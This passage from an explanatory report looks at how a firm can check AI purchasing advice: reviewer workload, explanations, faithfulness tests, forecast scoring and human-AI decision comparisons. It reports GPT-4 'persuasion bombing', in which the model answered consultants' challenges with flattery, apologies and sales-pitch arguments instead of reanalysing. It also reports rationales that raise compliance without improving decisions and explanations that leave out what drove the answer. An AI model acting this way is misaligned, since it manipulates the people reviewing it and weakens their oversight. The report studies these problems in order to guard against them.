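The catch rate also depends on how much there is to review. Naito's condition for reviewing every item properly is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the time available. Tarnbrook has 800 reviewing hours, about 13% of the 6,000 it needs, so its buyers spend only 24 minutes on each item.

If the AI makes V recommendations a year, a share p of them contain an error, and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, then reviewers catch V × p × d errors and miss V × p × (1 − d). At Tarnbrook, the buyers catch 2,000 × 3.4% × 44%, or about 30, and miss 2,000 × 3.4% × 56%, or about 38. Suppose the AI now makes 4,000 recommendations a year, and the buyers, with half the time for each, catch 22% of the errors instead of 44%. They would still catch about 30 errors, so a manager who tracked only that figure would think nothing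 had changed, but they would miss about 106 instead of 38.

Something like this may be happening in software companies, where a colleague normally reviews each proposed change to the code (a pull request) before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

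The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a person wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without commenting roughly doubled.

He and colleagues found no sign that the reviewers were missing more errors. The share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that neither measure captures every defect or how hard the code will be to maintain. People who approved changes without comment may still have read them carefully, or the AI reviewers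 may have caught what people no longer looked for. Planting errors could have distinguished these explanations by showing what the human reviewers still caught.

The company was only one case, and it was unusually enthusiastic about AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked more broadly, examining between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter. It found that people now write about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, and that comments also declined on code written without AI. The paper takes this as a sign that reviewers pay less attention, though fewer comments could also mean better code.

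Adding AI reviewers doesn't seem to ease the load on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey with interviews, found no evidence that using AI for review removes the difficulty of keeping up. These results are correlations, and the interviews suggest that overloaded reviewers may be the ones who turn to AI.

Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. Naito calculates that if reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years. His model uses assumed growth rates and mainly concerns institutions such as patent offices, which can't control how much work they receive. Some evidence from patent offices suggests that when promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and fewer of those patents turn out to be valid.

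Unlike a patent office, Tarnbrook can reduce its review workload by asking for fewer recommendations. It could combine small orders, or use the old reorder rule for cheap parts instead of AI advice. If that cut the number needing review to 500, the buyers would have 96 minutes for each. To measure whether the extra time helps, Tarnbrook can plant errors in both short and long reviews.

### Whether explanations help reviewers

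The best direct test so far suggests that explanations can make bad recommendations harder to catch, even though they let reviewers look for the step that went wrong.

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 early-stage innovations for a real competition, a global health challenge run by MIT Solve. They decided which entries should go on to the next round. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI help made better decisions than those working alone and were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation, especially when it was to reject an entry. Those who saw rationales followed the advice more often than those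 who saw only recommendations, but their decisions were no better.

An earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports that when the AI rejected an entry on objective grounds, such as a missing requirement, adding a rationale made no significant difference to whether evaluators followed it. When the AI rejected an entry on a matter of judgment, which is harder to check, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. This was equally true of the 72 experts and the 156 community volunteers.

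*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a later version of the research, recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with explanations did not. The explanations led evaluators to reject more entries that an independent expert panel would have advanced. They also reduced what the researchers call "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The versions differ on whether advice with an explanation is better than no advice, but in each, explanations increased compliance without improving decisions.

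The experiment used a panel's opinion as its standard, and nobody yet knows which innovations will succeed. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a better one might write explanations worth following. Still, the finding has some support from other fields. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images with AI help, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good. Naito notes that explanations have often failed to reduce people's excessive trust in automation.

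Explanations can help when they give reviewers information they can use. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and saw an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When an explanation showed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override it. In a second experiment, explanations made decisions more accurate when they complemented what participants already knew, although participants undervalued them. These explanations gave people a specific fact about the prediction to combine with their own information, whereas the GPT-4 rationales mostly gave them an argument for agreeing.

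Tarnbrook's AI should therefore show its buyers the price, the delivery history and the date of each figure before any argument for the order. Tarnbrook could also test the effect of explanations by showing them for only half of the planted errors, chosen at random. With 25 errors in each group, the test would detect only a very large difference in catch rates. Tarnbrook would need roughly 160 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 15-point difference, so it would have to combine several years of tests or share results with other customers of the same software.

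### When reviewers argue with the AI

A careful reviewer reads the explanation and asks the AI about anything that looks wrong, but this can also go badly. One study examined what happened when Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned GPT-4's answers to a business problem. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244 consultants. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article from the business school where one of the researchers works, reports 72 consultants who tried to validate the output. The larger number may be everyone who took part in the experiment.

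The consultants had to analyse an invented company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics in its favour. When the consultant questioned it further, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, the replies used a wider range of arguments and came to resemble a sales pitch. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

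This is good evidence that questioning a model can lead it to argue harder for its answer instead of analysing the problem again. It is weaker evidence that reviewers make worse decisions as a result, because Walsh describes GPT-4's tactics in detail but doesn't report how often they persuaded the consultants. Repeating a conclusion is also the right response when the conclusion is correct. A newer model may behave differently, and a model that changed its answer whenever a buyer objected would be no easier to supervise.

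There are better measurements of how persuasive AI can be, but they concern political opinions and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), the University of Oxford and others, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people's ratings 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

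The AI's advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Knowing more about the issue gave people little protection. The advantage was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more.

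The participants in these experiments were not checking an order for compressors, and the developers of a purchasing system have no reason to instruct it to change people's minds. But the AI argued for positions that the researchers had assigned to it, so its success in persuading people did not depend on having found the better answer. A buyer who feels convinced after ten long replies has therefore learned little about whether the recommendation is sound.

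Tarnbrook can limit its exposure by capping the length of the AI's replies, though a short reply may leave out something the buyer needs. Checking outside the conversation, as Walsh also recommends, would be more effective. A buyer who doubts a delivery time can check it better against the supplier's past delivery notes than by asking the AI again. In her test, the quality manager can record whether buyers questioned the AI about a planted error and whether they then withdrew a correct objection.

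### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

An explanation helps a reviewer find faulty reasoning only if it describes the reasoning that produced the recommendation. Researchers call such an explanation faithful. An explanation can be clear, convincing and factually correct without being faithful.

According to Lane and colleagues, a language model produces both its recommendation and its rationale by generating likely text from patterns in its training data. The rationale is so a plausible explanation that fits the recommendation, rather than a record of how the model reached it. People do something similar when they justify a choice they made on instinct, but a manager can at least ask a colleague who watched them make it.

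Many newer systems write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word a model writes can influence the words that follow, so these steps can affect the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot. That makes them more informative, but they may still be incomplete. Something in the question could influence the answer without appearing in the steps, or the model could reach an answer early and then write steps that lead to it. Users may also see only a summary of the chain of thought.

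Tarnbrook can test for some of this without access to the model's internal workings. It takes 40 old steel orders and asks the AI for a recommendation on each, first with the suppliers in their original order and then with the list reversed. It repeats each version several times, because the AI's answers vary by chance. If the AI's usual choice changes when the list is reversed in 12 cases, yet every explanation cites only price and delivery time, then the explanations for those 12 cases have left out something that affected the result. Tarnbrook could test the plant advice in the same way, by adding a line to the question saying that the operations director favours leasing.

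The test can only show that an explanation is unfaithful. If reversing the list changes nothing, Tarnbrook has ruled out one hidden influence, but there could be many others. A change in the answer is more informative than a change in the wording, since there are many ways to explain the same choice.

Faithfulness is easier to check when the AI works by writing and running code, because the code is a record of the calculation. Virk and Liu compared each of their AI's explanations with its code and corrected any that didn't match before showing them to participants. Tarnbrook could keep the code behind its demand model and pay an analyst to make the same comparison. The code would show that the model assumes 6% growth every year, but not why the AI chose that figure.

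Even when an explanation is perfectly faithful, the reviewer still has most of the work to do. The marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's study read accurate descriptions of what the AI had done but still missed that it had ignored holidays. To find such an omission, a reviewer has to think about what the analysis should include before reading it. Tarnbrook's buyers could start each full review by writing a short list of what they want to know about the supplier, before they open the AI's recommendation.

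## Scoring forecasts once outcomes arrive

Once results arrive, Tarnbrook can judge some of the AI's advice without following its reasoning, by comparing what the AI predicted with what happened. Most recommendations don't state a prediction, but they can imply one. For example, "Buy 400 compressors from Supplier A" only makes sense if the AI expects Supplier A to deliver on time and doesn't expect the price to fall next week. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an essay by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, makes the general point that every decision contains an implicit forecast.

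### Turning advice into forecasts

To be scored, a forecast needs an event, a deadline, a source that will settle the answer, and a probability. For the compressors, it could be "Supplier A delivers all 400 by 14 May, according to the warehouse log: 90%". The AI should give the probability with the recommendation, because a figure requested a week later may come from a different calculation. Tarnbrook also needs a forecast from its baseline, which would be 80% for every order if 80% of past orders arrived on time.

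The case for building the plant rests on assumptions that Tarnbrook can test long before 2032. The decision record already contains a 12-month forecast of orders, and the AI could add four more forecasts:

| Forecast made on 2 March 2026 | AI's probability | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Orders grow by at least 6% by March 2027. | 80% | Demand keeps growing. |
| The bank offers a loan below 7% in September 2026. | 85% | Tarnbrook can afford the debt. |
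| The builder finishes the foundations by November 2026, no more than 5% over the quote. | 65% | The plant will cost about $40 million. |
| The largest customer orders at least as much as last year. | 75% | The customer will renew in 2027. |
| No competitor announces a new plant in the region by March 2027. | 70% | Tarnbrook can fill the extra capacity. |

By March 2027, the board will be able to use these forecasts to judge whether the AI's picture of the business was roughly right, but they leave out a lot. Demand could grow for a year and then stop. Strong orders would also support leasing, so they don't show that building was the better choice. Five results are also very few, especially since a recession could make most of the forecasts wrong at once.

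It is also unclear how well accuracy over one year predicts accuracy over six. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who made long-range forecasts in 2022. Some were experts in their subject and others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven forecasting record. The two groups performed about equally well overall on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, so the early results gave little reason to prefer either group's long-range forecasts.

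### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the AI gives a 90% chance that an order will arrive on time, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 when the order is on time and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 when it is late. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

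The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same 90% forecast scores 0.11 when the order is on time and 2.30 when it is late. The two rules differ most for forecasts close to certainty. Raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the penalty for a late order from 0.81 to 0.98 under the Brier score, but from 2.30 to 4.61 under the logarithmic score. If a 100% forecast is wrong, the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

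Both rules reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is q but reports p. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting a probability p equal to the probability q they believe. For the logarithmic score, the expected loss is −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q.

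Someone who believes 70% expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21 if they say 70%, 0.25 if they hedge with 50% and 0.30 if they claim certainty. If the rule used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of the squared difference, the same person would expect a loss of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so exaggerating would improve their expected score. Even a rule that rewards honest forecasts only works if the forecaster wants the best average score. A buyer who gets a bonus only for finishing first has a reason to gamble on extreme forecasts.

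Here is the Brier score for five Tarnbrook orders, with the question "Will it arrive on time?":

| Order | AI | Baseline | Result | AI's score | Baseline's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressors, usual supplier | 95% | 80% | On time | 0.0025 | 0.04 |
| Sheet steel | 90% | 80% | On time | 0.0100 | 0.04 |
| Copper tube | 60% | 80% | Late | 0.3600 | 0.64 |
| Fans | 85% | 80% | On time | 0.0225 | 0.04 |
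| Compressors, new supplier | 90% | 80% | Late | 0.8100 | 0.64 |
| Average | | | | 0.241 | 0.280 |

The AI beat the baseline by 0.039. But if the copper tube had arrived on time, the baseline would have done better, scoring 0.160 to the AI's 0.201 (lower is better), so the ranking depends on a single delivery.

### Calibration and telling cases apart

Forecasts are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90% of the orders to which the AI gives a 90% chance of arriving on time should do so. Good calibration isn't enough to make forecasts useful. The baseline forecast of 80% for every order is perfectly calibrated if 80% of orders arrive on time, but it doesn't help a buyer work out which orders to worry about.

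Suppose half of Tarnbrook's orders go to suppliers who are on time 95% of the time and half to suppliers who are on time 65% of the time. The baseline's Brier score is 0.160. An AI system that forecasts 95% for the reliable suppliers and 65% for the others is just as well calibrated, but it scores about 0.138 because its forecasts distinguish the two groups. A third system also distinguishes them, but its forecasts of 75% and 45% are 20 percentage points too low. It scores about 0.178, which is worse than the baseline.

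The system whose forecasts are too low may still be more useful than the baseline, because Tarnbrook can correct it by adding 20 points to every forecast. No such adjustment would help the baseline distinguish between suppliers. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that a statistical correction of this kind improved AI systems' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Tarnbrook should calculate the correction from one set of orders and score it on another, because scoring it on the same orders would make it look better than it is.

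### How many forecasts a track record needs

To compare the AI with the baseline, Tarnbrook calculates the difference between their Brier scores on each order and averages the differences. The number of orders it needs depends on the size of the average difference (d) and on how much the differences vary from order to order (their standard deviation, s):

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s ÷ d)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the AI is better by 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.15, Tarnbrook needs (2.8 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 440 independent forecasts with known results. The standard deviation in the table of five orders is similar, at 0.16. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 would take four times as many.

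At 2,000 orders a year, Tarnbrook places 440 in less than three months and has the results 90 days later. But the forecasts for these orders are unlikely to be independent. If a port strike delays 40 shipments, Tarnbrook has seen how the AI handled one strike, which is much less evidence than 40 independent results.

A standard adjustment divides the number of forecasts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of forecasts in each group that shares a cause and r is the correlation between their score differences. With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 4.8, so 440 forecasts provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. Tarnbrook would need about 2,100 forecasts, slightly more than a year's orders, to match 440 independent ones. The correlation is usually a guess at first, but Tarnbrook can estimate it from past deliveries.

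### How good AI forecasting is in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast short-term public events about as well as expert humans, but there is too little evidence to say which are better.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a continuing test called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives a Brier score of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for Grok 4.20 a year later. Superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017.

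In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. By August, Cassi scored 76.6 on those questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. On this index, perfect forecasts score 100 and always forecasting 50% scores 50.

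The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. The institute lists the age of the human data among its caveats and planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters, who normally work in teams, worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but its objection is reasonable.

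A bigger problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price, which is already a crowd's estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that copying this price would score 70.9. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none was clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. The analysis is pseudonymous and has not been peer reviewed, but its code is public. Tarnbrook should make the same comparison. If its AI system sees the supplier's promised delivery date, the baseline should include a forecast that the supplier will deliver on that date.

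Metaculus puts the same questions to its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records, and to a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ Pros' probability), where each probability is the one that group gave to the actual result. Zero means the two groups did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

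| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual result about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives a 95% interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for that season, from 99 questions. With results that vary this much, Metaculus would need about 1,650 questions to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 1.25.

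*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot in the summer tournament. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best bots. Tarnbrook therefore can't assume that its own system forecasts like an expert just because the best bots do.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, which anyone can enter. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer cup. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a bot won it on 5 September and that others came second and fifth. The bot's win doesn't make 15% a bad forecast, since events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven.

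These contests provide much less evidence about the second plant. The cup's questions resolve within about four months, but the AI's forecast is for 2032. The forecast is also conditional. It concerns how full the plant will be if Tarnbrook builds it, so nobody can score it if Tarnbrook doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but researchers are still working on a test that would show by how much.

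### The Nvidia experiment

A system can forecast well on its own and still make the people who use it worse at forecasting. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) tested this with about 300 managers and executives. They looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price, and each privately forecast its price in a month. Half then discussed the question with colleagues and half consulted ChatGPT, after which everyone could revise their forecast.

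The executives who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. The researchers, quoted in ARPU, suggest this happened because people in a group discover that others disagree and settle somewhere in the middle, and because no executive wants to be the one with an absurdly high forecast.

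The finding about accuracy is much weaker than you might expect from the number of participants, because they all forecast the same price. Suppose the share price starts at $100, the ChatGPT group's average forecast is $110 and the discussion group's is $102. The discussion group is closer if the price ends below $106, and the ChatGPT group if it ends above. One piece of news about Nvidia could decide the result, and repeating the experiment with 3,000 executives that month wouldn't have helped. A single price shows whose forecast was closer this time, but not who forecasts better. It also can't show whether anyone was overconfident, because even someone with perfectly calibrated 90% ranges misses one time in ten.

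The finding about optimism is stronger because it compares two groups of about 150 people and doesn't depend on what the price did later. The study had no third group of people who reconsidered on their own, so it is hard to say how much of each group's change came from the advice.

In separate research, *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were too optimistic about stock returns overall and that their confidence intervals were too narrow. The models also expected recent trends to continue, although individual stock returns tend to reverse. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), the researchers studying executives chose Nvidia because its price had risen so much. A habit of extending trends would produce the most optimism about such a stock, which makes the Nvidia result more believable,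 although Chen and colleagues studied models on their own, not executives using them.

Tarnbrook can run a better version of this experiment using the 100 full purchasing records it keeps each year. In each record, buyers can forecast delivery before and after seeing the AI's advice. Scoring both forecasts for 100 different orders would be enough to detect an average change of about 0.04 in the Brier score, if the changes vary as much as in the earlier calculation and the orders are independent.

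### How a good score can mislead

People tend to ask the questions that are easiest to score. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions include whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which is not the kind of problem its clients bring. Dominus found that about half the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the market had nearly settled them. At Tarnbrook, hundreds of forecasts about routine deliveries could hide poor forecasts about new suppliers. The quality manager should first list the forecasts on which a recommendation depends, then report how many of them she could score.

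The mix of questions also affects comparisons over time. The superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traces the fall to harder questions entering the pool. Tarnbrook should therefore compare the AI with the baseline on the same orders, rather than this year's average with last year's.

Scoring should also wait until every deadline in the group has passed. A forecast that an order will arrive on time is settled as soon as the order arrives, but if the order is late, the forecast is settled only at the deadline. A count taken before then therefore overstates the success rate. ForecastBench's provisional rankings have changed in a similar way as more questions resolved. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked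 above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April.

#### Leaked answers in back-tests

In a back-test, the AI forecasts past events whose results are already known. Tarnbrook could score thousands of old orders this way in a day, but the results may have been in the AI's training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date fails, because the model can't reliably identify when it learned something.

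Answers can also leak through the search engine or the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a search limited to earlier dates still returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021. It also describes how journalists stop writing about a company after it shuts down, so someone who later uses news reports to write test questions will probably leave that company out. Tarnbrook would make the same mistake if it tested the AI only on suppliers it still uses, because the suppliers that went bankrupt would be missing.

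*AI Forecasting in 2026* describes a paper that claimed an AI system had beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The AI's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's, before a statistical correction that the researchers applied only to the AI, and an informal check on other questions failed to reproduce the result. Some developers who used strict date limits have since done well on live questions, so back-tests can be useful for choosing between systems. Tarnbrook's delivery dates are probably not in any model's training data, but steel prices and supplier bankruptcies are. Tarnbrook should therefore back-test only on orders placed after the model's training data ends, and confirm the result on live orders.

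#### Model changes

A track record applies only to the model, settings and sources of information that produced it. Metaculus ran GPT-5.1 with the same prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, and the higher level scored 11.3 against other bots while the standard one scored 4.6. A supplier could change this setting without telling Tarnbrook. Newer models aren't reliably better. GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the higher level, less than GPT-5.1, although that difference could be chance.

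This is a serious problem for Tarnbrook, which needs about six months to collect and score 440 independent forecasts, and well over a year if the forecasts are correlated. By then, the supplier may have replaced the model. Tarnbrook can't solve this by keeping an old model indefinitely, because the model's knowledge goes out of date. It can ask the supplier to run both versions on the same new orders for a few months, and score each separately. The old model's record is still a reason to expect similar performance from the new one, but it can't replace a new test.

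#### The wrong objective

Accurate forecasts can lead to bad advice if the AI pursues the wrong goal. Suppose it correctly gives a 10% chance that the production line will run out of compressors, and Tarnbrook could prevent this by paying $2,000 for faster delivery. If the AI assumes that a stopped line costs $5,000, the expected loss is $500 and it advises against paying. If a stopped line really costs $60,000, the expected loss is $6,000 and Tarnbrook should pay. The forecast is the same in both cases, so no forecasting score would reveal the mistake.

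Tarnbrook should therefore keep the AI's probabilities separate from the costs and values it combines them with, so that the production manager can set the cost of a stopped line.

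## Comparing decisions made with AI, without it and by AI alone

Accurate forecasts don't guarantee better purchases, because a buyer can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. To find out whether the AI improves purchasing decisions, Tarnbrook has to compare those made by buyers alone, by buyers with the AI, and by the AI alone.

Suppose Tarnbrook does this for 100 decisions about whether to buy a material now or wait a month. The materials have published prices, so it later learns which choice was cheaper, whichever it made. Buyers alone choose correctly 70% of the time, the AI alone 82%, and buyers with the AI 78%.

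The AI improved the buyers' decisions by 8 percentage points. This is augmentation, which means that people with AI do better than people alone. But buyers with the AI did 4 points worse than the AI alone, so there was no synergy, which would require them to do better than both the buyers alone and the AI alone. A test of buyers with and without the AI would have shown the 8-point gain but not the 4-point shortfall. If the test had only compared buyers alone with the AI alone, it would have shown which was better, but not how well buyers decide when they use the advice.

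Sometimes only augmentation matters. For example, if the law requires a person to decide, the company can't use the AI alone, so it only needs to know whether the advice improves the person's decisions.

The same 100 decisions can supply all three results if each buyer writes down an answer, reads the AI's recommendation and then gives a final answer. But a buyer who knows advice is coming may think less carefully about the first answer. Tarnbrook could avoid this by choosing at random which decisions come with advice, but it would then need more decisions.

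### What experiments have found so far

The largest summary of such experiments is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. Its AI agents find new papers on people working with generative AI, extract their results and update the averages. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Each effect size is a measured difference in performance, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

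People with AI did better than people alone, with an average g of 0.53 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. Only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The typical result was therefore augmentation without synergy, as in the Tarnbrook example.

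The same researchers had found this pattern with older systems, most of which were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.23). When people alone outperformed AI alone, the combination did better still (g = 0.46). When AI alone outperformed people alone, the combination did worse than the AI (g = −0.54).

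Two tasks from one of those studies show the contrast. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 69%. When identifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and people with the AI 90%. The interface, the source of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same in both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves, although they didn't test this directly.

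The 2026 analysis looked for conditions, called moderators, that went with better or worse results:

- AI helped people much more when it was better than they were at the task. This advantage was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose between options. In creative tasks, people and AI performed more alike.
- Dividing the work, so that people and AI handled different parts, went with more augmentation and with better results on synergy.
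- AI that gave explanations went with more augmentation. The 2024 analysis had found no such effect.
- Participants recruited from online crowdwork sites benefited less than others.

These are correlations, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many conditions without correcting for the number of tests. Studies with explanations may also have differed from those without in other ways. The field experiment by Lane and colleagues is better evidence on the effect of explanations because it assigned them at random. In that experiment, explanations increased compliance without improving decisions.

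The averages are also a poor guide to any one company, because more than 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Small experiments found larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when journals reject small studies with disappointing results. Removing 8 unusual experiments shrinks the synergy estimate from −0.35 to −0.20. The estimate is also probably a little too pessimistic, because the researchers picked the better of people and AI after seeing the scores, and when two scores are close, the higher one is usually partly due to luck.

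AI agents did nearly all the work of selecting papers and extracting data, and the evidence that they did it well is limited. The researchers themselves checked 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 90% of the decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full reading. It also found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in another 30 papers. However, the two models could make some of the same mistakes.

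Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the AI systems in it are probably well behind those in use in late 2026. A stronger AI makes augmentation more likely but also raises the standard for synergy.

### When a combination can beat both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out the conditions for synergy mathematically. Their simplest case assumes that when the person and the AI give the same answer, that answer becomes the decision. Any gain or loss then has to come from the disagreements. This is one way Tarnbrook's 100 decisions could have produced 70%, 82% and 78%:

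| Buyer's first answer | AI's answer | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 22 |

The buyers overrode the AI 12 times, keeping a right answer 4 times and a wrong one 8 times. They switched to the AI's answer 20 times, correcting a mistake 14 times and abandoning a right answer 6 times. The two comparisons follow from these counts:

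- Buyers with AI minus AI alone = good overrides − bad overrides = 4 − 8 = −4
- Buyers with AI minus buyers alone = good switches − bad switches = 14 − 6 = 8

Synergy requires both differences to be positive. For Tarnbrook, this means more than half of the buyers' overrides have to be right. The number of overrides doesn't matter much. If the buyers made only three overrides and two were right, they would beat the AI by one decision in 100.

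Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then gave a final one. Five of the studies used a simulated AI. They found synergy in three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and when clinicians overrode it, they were wrong more often than right.

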